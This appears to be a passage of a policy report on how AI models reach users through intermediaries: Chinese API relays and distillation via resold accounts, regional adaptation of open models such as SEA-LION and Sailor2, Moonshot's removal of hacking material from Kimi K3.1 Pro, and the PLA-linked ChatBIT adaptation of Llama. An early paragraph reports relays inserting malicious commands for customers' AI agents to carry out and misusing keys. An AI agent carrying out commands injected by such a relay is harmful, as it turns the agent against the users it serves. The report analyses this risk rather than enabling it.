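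Buyers can cheaply test whether a relay provides the model it advertises. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly asks a model to pick a number or a color from a list. Each model has its own pattern of choices, so the relay's answers can be compared with a sample from the official model. A check of 250 requests costs less than five US cents. A buyer in China can't easily collect the official sample, but someone abroad could collect it once and share it. A dishonest relay operator might still pass the test by recognizing the requests and sending them to the real model.

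Some relays attack their customers, which is worse than selling them a weak model. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* cites a measurement of 428 relays in which nine inserted malicious commands for the customer's AI agent to carry out, and 18 misused passwords or keys that passed through them. Wu's team found no confirmed tampering in 3,332 answers, but its requests contained no valuable passwords for a relay to steal.

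### Resold accounts and the training of rival models

Since February 2026, American companies and agencies have accused Chinese AI developers of using resold and fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers everywhere distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

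Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them and DeepSeek for about 150,000. According to Anthropic, the companies bought access from commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. If so, people who bought resold access for ordinary uses, such as help with homework, also helped hide the companies' data collection.

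OpenAI made a similar complaint the same month in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. It said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party relays that hid where the requests came from, as The News reported. It also mentioned networks of "unauthorized resellers of OpenAI's services," according to the Taipei Times (2026). In April, a White House memo quoted by Lawfare described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts."

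Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that Anthropic told two senators Alibaba had used the accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic put Alibaba's total exchanges for May through July at more than 151 million. Both periods include May and June, so either most of the traffic came in July or Anthropic's first search missed much of it.

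Also in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and described a gray market of relays that gets around American restrictions. They also listed other routes, including cloud providers and premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers. Closing down the resellers would therefore make distillation harder without ending it, since the companies have the money and staff to find another route.

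China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations "groundless and legally unsound," according to EconoTimes. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report from November, reports that when American officials raised the matter at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing concrete. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

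The accusers' evidence shows that distillation happened on a large scale, but does not settle how much it helped. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found the practice described openly. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that military researchers did it too. But a commentary from Fudan University points out that Anthropic used its February announcement to argue for limits on chip exports to China, so Anthropic had a reason to stress how much distillation helped.

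The timeline in the agencies' advisory also can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions.

The number of exchanges doesn't settle the matter either, because a few good examples can improve a model a lot. In a project that Reuters describes, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a large Qwen model. By that standard, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have been plenty, and much of MiniMax's 13 million may have been repetitive. The project also shows that human translators may have little to do, since one American model wrote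 the answers and another translated them.

### What foreign access still adds

For everyday tasks, a person in China probably gains little from an American model now. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax all had models in the top 15 of the Artificial Analysis ranking in February 2026, according to TechInformed. A student in Xi'an can use one of them in Chinese to correct an essay, without going through a reseller. The buyers who paid for GPT-4o mini and apparently got Qwen may never have noticed, which suggests that they didn't need the American model for their tasks. This isn't proof, because people often can't tell a good medical or legal answer from a bad one.

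Some of the demand is for particular models, regardless of their ability. A researcher publishing a comparison of GPT-5 and Gemini needs those two models, even if a Chinese one would do every task just as well. That probably explains part of the resold access in Zhang's 187 papers, so that access is a poor guide to what other customers want.

Chinese developers' own use of American models is the clearest sign that those models still offer something extra. The US agencies say that MiniMax, which builds models for programming, used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to write and improve its own software. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If both accounts are right, the newest American models were worth having for difficult programming, and older ones quickly lost their value.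 Programming is also the area most likely to involve a dual-use capability.

Distillation complicates the comparison with Chinese models. If those models are good partly because their developers trained them on outputs from Claude and GPT, they don't show what people in China would have had without resellers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. The reseller supplies the answer once, the developer trains a model on it, and millions of people who have never bought resold access use that model. If the model is open-weight, people outside China can use it too. Resellers may therefore have spread more capability through a few large customers than through all their small ones.

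How much more depends on whether the US official or the two people who spoke to Reuters are closer to the truth, which recent events may help to settle. In October, Anthropic said early results showed that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. If distillation was the main reason Chinese models caught up, they should start to fall behind in programming and agent tasks over the next few generations, unless their developers find the same data elsewhere. If they keep pace, engineering and research in China probably mattered more, and the resellers less.

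## Open models adapted for Southeast Asian languages

Unlike a reseller, who passes on a model unchanged, an intermediary with an open-weight model can train it on text in another language and give the result away. Two of the best-documented examples are SEA-LION, which the Singapore government funds, and Sailor2, which a company's research lab built with outside volunteers. Both teams have described their methods in detail, and anyone can run their models beside the originals, so it is easier to measure an intermediary's contribution here than in the Chinese resale market.

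### Who makes SEA-LION and Sailor2

AI Singapore, a national program at the National University of Singapore, began SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) in 2023. SEA-LION is one of two language models in a S$70 million government program, according to Tan (2025) in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) list 11 languages in *SEA-LION*: English, Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Malay, Thai, Burmese, Lao, Filipino, Tamil and Khmer.

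*Sailor2* (Dou, Liu et al., 2025) describes a model for English, Chinese and 13 Southeast Asian languages, from Indonesian, with 268 million speakers, to Waray, a Philippine language with 3 million. Sea AI Lab in Singapore led the project, with contributors from universities, companies and volunteer groups. The team built the model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and had built the first Sailor on Qwen1.5 a year earlier.

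SEA-LION has changed its base model, the existing model that developers adapt, several times. AI Singapore stopped using Meta's Llama, but it never relied on Alibaba's Qwen alone. *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (TechNode, November 2025) reported a move from an American supplier to a Chinese one. *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026) repeated the story in its headline the following July.

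| SEA-LION version | Published | Base models | Makers of the base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| v3 | 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | Meta, Google |
| v4 | 2025 | Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-32B and smaller Qwen models | Google, Alibaba |
| v4.5 | May 2026 | Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 E2B | Alibaba, Google |
| v4.8 | September 2026 | Nemotron 3, in two sizes | Nvidia |

The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, or weights. Google DeepMind describes the Gemma version of v4 in *AI Singapore*, and Montalan (2026) announced both versions of v4.5. Two months after Ho's article, AI Singapore published *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), which uses Nvidia's models. Alibaba gave technical support for the Qwen version of v4, and Google's cloud service provided the computers for the Gemma version.

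### How adaptation works

Teams adapting a model first choose a base model. Ng's team picked Gemma 2 because it was already the best of the candidates in several languages, and Llama 3.1 to check that the method also worked on a weaker model. Size also matters because users have to run the adapted model. Sea AI Lab's *Sailor2* (2024) reports strong demand for models of 8 and 20 billion parameters for everyday products.

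Dou's team then collected web pages from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, dating from 2013 to 2024, and added public PDFs. To reduce repetition, the team kept only the fullest copy of the page at each web address, which cut the text almost in half, and deleted lines that recurred constantly, such as menus, which removed nearly 5%. The team also filtered out poor writing and near-identical documents.

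The remaining text was very unevenly spread across languages. Thai has 70 million speakers and Javanese 82 million, but the team had 61 billion tokens of Thai and only 0.3 billion of Javanese. It therefore used only part of its Vietnamese text and repeated the Burmese text between three and four times.

To find the best pages in languages with little text, Dou's team also machine-translated good English documents, trained a small classifier to recognize similar text, and kept the 20% of web pages it ranked highest. This saves people a lot of reading, but it may favor pages that resemble translated English over, say, a village newsletter.

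Some adapters then extend the tokenizer, perhaps with tokens for common Lao syllables, so that Lao text needs fewer tokens. But each new token needs its own input and output weights, which were not trained in the base model. AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokenizer for v4.8 to avoid such changes, although it splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. *SEA-LION-v4.8* warns that extra training text can't fully make up for the extra splitting.

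The next step is continued pretraining, in which the model trains on next-token prediction, as it did originally, but now mostly on regional text. As its weights change, it can lose older abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers limit this by mixing in text similar to the original training data. Sailor2 trained on about 500 billion tokens, of which 100 billion were mainly English and Chinese. For SEA-LION v3, Ng's team tested several mixtures on 10 billion tokens each, then chose 55% regional text, 25% English and 20% code for the full 200 billion.

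Dou's team also added new layers to Qwen before this training, which increased the 7-billion-parameter model to 8 billion parameters and the 14-billion model to 20 billion. The team intended the new layers to store regional knowledge without overwriting what the old ones contained.

After continued pretraining, a model can continue a Thai sentence but may not answer a Thai question well. Developers fix this with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples, many of which other AI models wrote or translated. Dou's team used GPT-4o to translate 4.4 million examples from English. For another set, GPT-4o produced badly formatted Lao and Khmer text full of emojis, so the team switched to DeepSeek-V3 for those languages. Ng's team used Gemma and Qwen models to generate 5 million examples in regional languages, and also collected some written by people from the region.

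For v4.8, AI Singapore also used a form of distillation in which the new model writes an answer and a larger one, Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, scores every token. Suppose the next word in an Indonesian answer could be *nasi* (cooked rice) or *padi* (rice in the field). The new model gives each word a 50% probability, while the larger model gives *nasi* 90% and *padi* 10%. The penalty for this difference is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the possible words, where p is the new model's probability and q is the larger model's. Here it is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If training moves the new model to 75% and 25%, the penalty falls to about 0.09, and it reaches zero when the two models agree.

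Both SEA-LION teams also merged models, combining the weights of related versions, roughly by averaging them. Ng's team did this to recover abilities that earlier steps had damaged. For v4.8, AI Singapore merged its model with Nvidia's finished models.

Compression lets a model run on less powerful hardware. Pruning removes parts of the model. Dou's team used it to cut the 20-billion-parameter version of Sailor2 to 14 billion parameters and the 8-billion version to 3 billion. Quantization stores each weight less precisely. A 20-billion-parameter model needs about 40 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, but only about 10 at 4 bits, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. The smaller v4.8 model has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, so it runs faster, although it still needs memory for all 30 billion.

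The teams that adapt these models publish the weights. Dou's team released Sailor2 under the Apache 2.0 license and Ng's team chose the MIT license, both of which allow commercial use. Dou's team also published its data-cleaning and training code, so another group could repeat the process for a different language.

Adapting a model costs little compared with building one from scratch. The larger v4.8 model, with 120 billion parameters, took about 6,000 GPU-hours of continued pretraining and roughly 2,700 of fine-tuning. At $3 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $26,000. This excludes salaries, data collection and failed attempts, which probably cost much more, and the supplier's far larger spending on the base model. TechNode reports that Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens and that SEA-LION v4 added 100 billion, about 0.3%. Someone could adapt a model for a harmful purpose just as cheaply.

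### How much adapted models improve on their base

AI Singapore compares its models with the ones they were adapted from on SEA-HELM, a set of regional tests that native speakers helped write. A score of zero means the model did no better than guessing. The larger v4.8 model scored 63.4 on average across seven languages, compared with 49.3 for Nvidia's original. The smaller one scored 51.6, compared with 46.9 and 46.1 for the two Nvidia models it came from.

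Most of the larger model's gain came from Burmese and Tamil, which Nvidia's model handled very badly. Adaptation raised the Burmese score from 5.0 to 31.4 and the Tamil score from 21.8 to 56.4. The gains in other languages are harder to judge because the tables in *SEA-LION-v4.8* are inconsistent. For Vietnamese, the table of languages shows a rise from 55.3 to 70.4, but the eight skill scores that should make up those figures average 61.0 before adaptation and 64.9 after. By the skill averages, Filipino, Malay, Thai and Vietnamese each gained between about four and seven points. *SEA-LION-v4.8* reports that the smaller model improved in every language, but in Thai it did slightly worse than one of the two Nvidia models.

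The choice of base model can matter more than the adaptation. On the Tamil language tests in Ng's study, Llama 3.1 scored 15.4 before adaptation and 43.6 after. Google's Gemma 2, a model of similar size, scored 52.3 before adaptation and 58.8 after. A Tamil speaker using Llama would have gained more by switching to the unadapted Gemma than by waiting for the adapted Llama.

Gemma 2, a general model, also outscored regional models on questions from local school exams. In *SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025), it answered 62.4% correctly across Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. SeaLLMs v3, which its developers adapted from Qwen2, scored 59.1%, only 1.3 points more than Qwen2. Older versions of SEA-LION and Sailor scored 51.6% and 48.5%. A few months earlier, Guo, Dou and colleagues (2024) had found in *SailCompass* that regional models were still ahead of general ones, but by less than before.

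Sailor2 has a mixed record. Dou's team reports that the 20-billion-parameter version won half of its comparisons with GPT-4o in regional languages. When Ng's team tested the 8-billion version on SEA-HELM, it scored 43.1, slightly below the 7-billion version of Qwen2.5, which scored 44.6. Sailor2 was better than Qwen at conversation in Indonesian and Thai but much worse at following precise instructions, such as a required format. Ng's team was promoting a rival model, but SEA-HELM is a public test.

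*SEA-LION-v4.8* compares its models only with Nvidia's, so it doesn't show whether they beat other current models. The best hosted models are probably ahead in most of these languages, given that Claude scored 95% on translated exams in Bengali. TechNode reported in November 2025 that the Qwen version of SEA-LION v4 led all open models under 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM. A regional model may therefore be the best choice for someone who has to run a model on their own equipment, even if it adds little for someone with a ChatGPT account.

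### Local knowledge and scientific ability

Adapting a model might create new dual-use risks if it makes the model better at science or programming, but not if it only improves everyday writing in Thai, such as invitations.

In languages the base model already handled well, adaptation mostly added local knowledge. The larger v4.8 model gained 12 to 19 points on questions about local culture in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, but only 3 to 5 points on reasoning. In Tamil, however, its reasoning score rose from 2.8 to 41.0, and in Burmese its general knowledge score rose from zero to 34.6. Nvidia's base model probably already had much of that ability but couldn't use it in Tamil or Burmese.

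Ng's team also tested its models in English. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemma's score rose only from 14.8 to 15.1 after adaptation, and Llama's fell from 10.6 to 10.4. Llama's competition mathematics score rose from 17.5 to 22.6, but the fine-tuning included millions of examples focused on mathematics, code and reasoning, nearly all in English. Developers could have fine-tuned the model on those examples without adapting it to a new language.

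Sailor2 seems to have lost ability in science and mathematics. Ng's team compared the versions before fine-tuning and found that Qwen2.5 scored 18.9 in mathematics and Sailor2 scored 7.0. On a broad test of professional knowledge, the scores were 37.4 and 25.7. Dou's team says the extra layers kept English and Chinese abilities stable, but that is hard to reconcile with these results. The team also left code out of the training mixture to protect performance in Sailor2's languages, so the model may have become worse at programming too.

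So these projects have added little to the abilities that matter most for misuse, at least in the languages most people in the region use. Burmese and Tamil are possible exceptions. A programmer in Yangon who reads only Burmese could get far more from SEA-LION v4.8 than from Nvidia's original. But they could also translate requests into English first, as Hofman's team did with agents, or use another model that already handles Burmese better. SEA-HELM doesn't test programming or laboratory work, so it can't show how much of the difference would remain.

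### What adapted models inherit

An adapted model keeps most of its base model's strengths and weaknesses. According to AI Singapore, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL* got its ability to use tools and read very long documents directly from Alibaba's model. Developers who adapt a model may not know what else it has inherited, because most suppliers no longer publish their training data. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with available training data fell from 79% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

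Some inherited traits may appear in one language and not in another. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found heavy censorship in the Chinese answers of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and relatively little in its English, Spanish and Arabic ones. Anyone who adapted that model for Malay would have to test its Malay answers to find out which pattern they followed. An institute that tested only in English could miss the censorship.

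Whether an adapted model inherits safeguards depends partly on whether the adapters start from the raw pretrained version of the base model or the finished one. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests after pretraining, so the raw version has had little of this training. Dou's team started from raw versions of Qwen2.5, so Sailor2's refusals had to come mainly from its own fine-tuning. AI Singapore adapted the small Qwen version of SEA-LION v4 from a finished model. For v4.8, it started from raw versions and merged in finished ones at the end, which may have restored some of Nvidia's safeguards.

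Further training can also weaken a model's existing safeguards. The closest these projects come to a before-and-after test is the safety part of SEA-HELM, which checks whether a model can tell safe requests and answers from unsafe ones. The larger v4.8 model's score rose from zero to 65.6 in Tamil and from 21.4 to 34.7 in Malay, but fell from 55.2 to 49.3 in Indonesian and from 45.2 to 41.9 in Filipino. The smaller model's score fell in Indonesian, Malay and Thai and rose in Filipino and Vietnamese, compared with the Nvidia model it started from.

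These results don't show that adaptation generally makes models less safe. The rise in Tamil probably means that the model now understands the questions. The fall in Indonesian is more worrying because it happened at both model sizes and the base model already understood the language. But a model that correctly labels a request as unsafe might still carry it out. To measure the effect of adaptation on refusals, AI Singapore would have to send the same harmful requests to the base and adapted models in each language and count how often each one complied.

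### The material Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A supplier can also make a model less dangerous by leaving material out of its training. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 as fears grew about AI-powered cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the new model's improvement from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth.

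Everyone who later adapts the model inherits this choice. A model trained to refuse still has the dangerous ability, and someone may be able to uncover it with a little fine-tuning. If the dangerous material was left out of training instead, an adapter has to find it and teach it to the model, so a Thai company that adapts K3.1 Pro for customer service would not restore the hacking skill by accident.

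The protection is still modest, because a model that passes 81% of a hacking test can help an attacker a good deal. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so Moonshot may have removed little of what the base learned in pretraining. A determined group could also train the model on hacking material from elsewhere. Moonshot chose what to remove without input from the people adapting the model in Jakarta or Bangkok.

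Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* confirms that Moonshot released the weights on November 4, the deadline it had promised to meet. Moonshot can't take them back, and the UK's AI Security Institute has warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse," according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

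Few regional institutes could adapt K3.1 Pro directly. It has around 3 trillion parameters, about 25 times as many as the largest SEA-LION v4.8 model, and would need about 1,500 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per weight. They are more likely to distill it into a smaller model, as AI Singapore did with Nemotron 3 Ultra. A smaller model trained on its answers about cooking and tax forms would probably learn little about hacking.

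### Who supplies open models

Longpre's team studied how open models spread, using Hugging Face's own records of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. The team counted at most one download of a model per user per day. It also looked separately at models less than a year old, to leave out downloads by software that keeps fetching old models automatically.

Among models created in the last year of the data, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American developers for 15.8%, the first time China had led. Over the whole period, the American share was 27.5% and the Chinese share 6.3%. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team alone had 14% of the recent downloads, while Singapore had 0.2%.

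Three groups that mainly convert other people's models into formats that are easier to run accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads, a larger share than either country's developers had. One of them, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, about 80 times Singapore's share. These groups don't teach the models new languages. If downloads are any guide, far more people get help running a model than adapting it to their language.

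These national shares probably understate how much the world depends on Chinese and American base models. Downloads of a Qwen version of SEA-LION can count toward Singapore, which adapted it, or China, which built the base. Longpre's team used both methods in different parts of the study. The shares above appear to credit whoever published the copy, so a repackaged Qwen model would count toward an international group.

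Downloads, like the counts of guides and resold accounts in China, are an imperfect measure of use. The records show where a model's developer is based but not where its users live. Half of all downloads in 2025 were of models with 406 million parameters or fewer, much smaller than most SEA-LION versions, so many downloads may not have been for chatbots.

The data stop in August 2025, so China's lead may not have lasted. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss that month, and CAISI found that, one month after their respective releases, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many Hugging Face downloads as gpt-oss. AI Singapore's move to Nvidia in 2026 also suggests that groups adapting open models will switch to a base model from another country when a better one appears.

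### Why build regional models

Governments and companies have good reasons to build a regional model even if it adds little scientific ability. A public hospital in Thailand may not want to send patient records to an American or Chinese company, but it could run a SEA-LION model on its own computers. The training text for v4.8 included Thai medical reasoning. The hospital would be choosing among models it could run itself, so a few extra points on Thai tests may be worth having.

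Cultural fit is another reason. The Filipino part of SEA-HELM includes everyday situations that people in the Philippines helped write, and the model must give a response that would be appropriate there. The larger v4.8 model scored 71.7 on Filipino culture, compared with 53.1 for Nvidia's original. Advice that is sound in Chicago may still offend someone in Cebu, and a foreign supplier has little reason to notice.

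Commercial developers may also neglect languages whose speakers are few or poor. Sailor2 includes Cebuano, Ilocano and Waray, and in October 2026 the Indonesian technology group GoTo released a free model for Indonesian and four regional languages (Yeo, 2026, *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public*). But Dou's team had only 20 million tokens of high-quality Waray for the final stage of Sailor2's pretraining, out of about 60 billion, so Waray speakers may have gained very little.

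The most political argument for regional models is independence from foreign suppliers, which they achieve only in part. Users in Manila can keep running the copy of SEA-LION they already have. AI Singapore has also shown that it can switch between American and Chinese base models within months, which makes it hard for any one supplier to put pressure on it. But it still needs someone to publish good base models. If Alibaba, Google and Nvidia all stopped publishing them, AI Singapore could keep using v4.8, but it would have to pay for a new base model itself or fall further behind each year.

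## A Meta model adapted for Chinese military intelligence

An army can adapt an open-weight model with the same methods AI Singapore uses. In June 2024, six Chinese researchers, two of them from a military academy, described ChatBIT, a version of Meta's Llama that they had fine-tuned to answer military questions. Critics of open release have cited ChatBIT as evidence that publishing model weights helps rival armies. But the researchers showed only a small improvement over another chatbot, and the Chinese military has more recently asked for Chinese models in its public notices.

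### The ChatBIT paper

In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted to use language models for open-source intelligence, which means collecting and interpreting public information such as news reports and company websites. They considered existing models too prone to inventing facts, so they fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, on about 100,000 dialogue records they had collected online.

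Three of the six authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, which probably gave ChatBIT its name. One worked at Minzu University, and two worked at the Academy of Military Sciences, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The team had plenty of its own language expertise. Its first author, Zhang Huaping, created a well-known program for splitting Chinese text, which has no spaces, into words, according to Beijing Institute of Technology's *Huaping Zhang*.

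Accounts differ on which Llama the team used. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report, names Llama 2. The abstract names "LLaMA-13B", and Meta used that capitalization for the first version, so the team probably used that one. Meta had offered the first Llama only to approved researchers, but copies leaked online in March 2023. The team may therefore have benefited from a leak rather than from Meta's public release of Llama 2 that July.

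### What the 90% figure refers to

The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that another group had built from Llama. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and 3.2, 2.3 and 1.6 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Scores on these measures usually run from 0 to 100.

Dawn reported that ChatBIT had outperformed "some other AI models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable" as GPT-4. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) attributes the 90% figure to Vicuna, though a hurried reader of Dawn could easily take it as a score for ChatBIT. The comparison with GPT-4 is also slightly off, because Vicuna's developers had claimed about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, with GPT-4 as the judge. Nobody has published a comparison of ChatBIT with GPT-4.

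BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer, so a wrong answer can score higher than a right one. If the reference is "The ship has a crew of 300 sailors," the wrong answer "The ship has a crew of 500 sailors" shares seven of its eight words, while the right answer "About 300 people serve aboard" shares only one. These measures therefore can't establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that ChatBIT gave more accurate and reliable information.

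ChatBIT also had several advantages over Vicuna whose effects the comparison can't separate. Its developers had trained it on military questions, so it may have learned both the facts and the usual wording of the answers. Vicuna's developers had trained it mostly on English conversations, so if the test was in Chinese, part of the gap may reflect ChatBIT's better Chinese.

Cheung describes two examples from the paper. ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones when asked about the laboratory, while Vicuna got it wrong. ChatBIT also gave a fuller explanation of two Chinese measures of how much a weapon adds in combat. The researchers presumably chose examples that favored their model. An analyst could also have found the first answer on the laboratory's website.

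Cheung writes that the researchers considered ChatBIT ready for use. But they didn't say whether anyone had put it into service, according to Dawn, and they described strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions as uses to explore in the future.

### How developers made Llama useful in Chinese

The first Llama was a poor basis for a Chinese chatbot. Meta had trained it mostly on English, and its tokenizer included fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, according to *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (Cui, Yang and Yao, 2023). The tokenizer split each remaining character into three or four tokens, so one sentence of 28 characters took 35 tokens.

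Cui's team trained a second tokenizer on Chinese text and merged its 20,000 tokens with Llama's 32,000. Some tokens were in both, so the combined vocabulary had 49,953. The Chinese term for artificial intelligence then took one token instead of four, and the example sentence containing it took 16. The adapted model could read about twice as much Chinese at once and write it about twice as fast.

The team then trained the model on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text, or 120 gigabytes for a later version. To save money, it used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. If W is a table of weights and x is the input, the original layer computes Wx and the adapted one computes Wx + BAx, where B and A are much smaller tables. Suppose W is 4,000 by 4,000, or 16 million weights. If B is 4,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,000, the team trains only 64,000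 weights, or 0.4% as many. Cui's team also trained weights for its new vocabulary, which brought the total to between 2% and 6% of the model. The team used at most 48 graphics processors.

Finally, the team fine-tuned the model on between 2 million and 4.3 million examples, including some that ChatGPT had written or translated. It published the models, including one with 13 billion parameters, in April 2023, more than a year before the ChatBIT paper. Others did similar work. *BigTranslate* (2023) describes adding 6,223 Chinese tokens to Llama as a first step toward a model that translates more than 100 languages. The volunteer Chinese Llama Community trained Llama 2 further on Chinese text.

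These projects improved Llama's Chinese much more than its knowledge. In *LLaMA Beyond English*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared versions of Llama trained on different amounts of Chinese and had GPT-4 grade their answers from 0 to 3. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, the original Llama averaged 1.22, and a version first trained on another 100 billion tokens, including some English and code, averaged 2.11. After 950,000 examples, the scores were 2.38 and 2.46. A developer with enough Chinese examples could therefore skip most of the extra training.

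Zhao's team found no significant gain from the extra Chinese text on three of the four exams. The original 13-billion-parameter Llama outscored the 7-billion-parameter version with 100 billion extra tokens on three exams, one of them entirely in Chinese. So the larger model that the ChatBIT team chose probably contained more knowledge than a smaller one that produced better Chinese.

Zhao's team also questioned whether Llama needed a larger vocabulary. When both were fine-tuned on few examples, a version that kept the original tokenizer and trained on 0.5 billion Chinese tokens did better than Cui's, which trained on about 30 billion. Zhao's team writes that this held at every amount of fine-tuning, but its table shows Cui's version very slightly ahead with 950,000 examples.

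Training only on Chinese can also damage a model's English, and a model with poor English would be of little use for reading foreign news or studying the US Army. Zhao's team measured the damage with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. After training on a million Chinese sentences, Llama's perplexity fell from 10 to 5 on Chinese but rose from 15 to 199 on English. When the training data included some English, the English perplexity stayed at 15.

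It is unclear whether ChatBIT used any of this civilian work. The abstract names only LLaMA-13B as the base, and Cheung, who cites the paper, mentions no Chinese version. The team may have started with Meta's original, or with a Chinese version that it called by the original's name. ChatBIT's 100,000 examples fall between the amounts Zhao's team tested, so a Chinese version might have improved its answers a lot or hardly at all.

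### Meta's terms and the argument over open release

Meta's terms ban using its models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, the company's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use was unauthorized. Nover reports in *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* that Meta also took action against the developers but did not specify what. Meta could not take back the copies the developers already had.

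A Meta spokesperson also called the Llama version used for ChatBIT "outdated" and said it made no difference when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Meta had released several newer generations of Llama by the time Reuters published its report in November 2024.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens that most models train on. Her comparison is between fine-tuning and pretraining, which always takes far more text. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on only about 70,000 conversations. But Pineau's doubt about what the team achieved is reasonable. If each record had 300 tokens, the collection had 30 million, enough to teach a model how to answer military questions but not much about the world's armed forces.

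Cheung argues that Meta's approach relied on trust and calls its restrictions "paper tigers". RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, warns that once a developer releases an open model, anyone can modify it for military use, and the license is hard to enforce. Both are right that the ChatBIT team needed Llama's weights to fine-tune it, but the PLA might still have had a similar chatbot if Meta had kept them secret.

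*Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the American company Scale AI also adapted Llama for the US military, training its Defense Llama on military doctrine and humanitarian law. Meta allowed this by making an exception to its terms for US national security work in November 2024. In practice, Meta's ban on military use restricted only those who chose to follow it, and Meta could lift it for a government it wanted to help.

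Military researchers can also learn from a model whose weights are secret, as long as they can get its answers. In July 2026, Reuters reported that researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyberwarfare unit had used GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI never released, to summarize military software code. They trained a Chinese model on the summaries and ran it on the military's network, according to AsiaOne. Researchers at a university with close ties to the weapons industry used Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a model that monitors social media.

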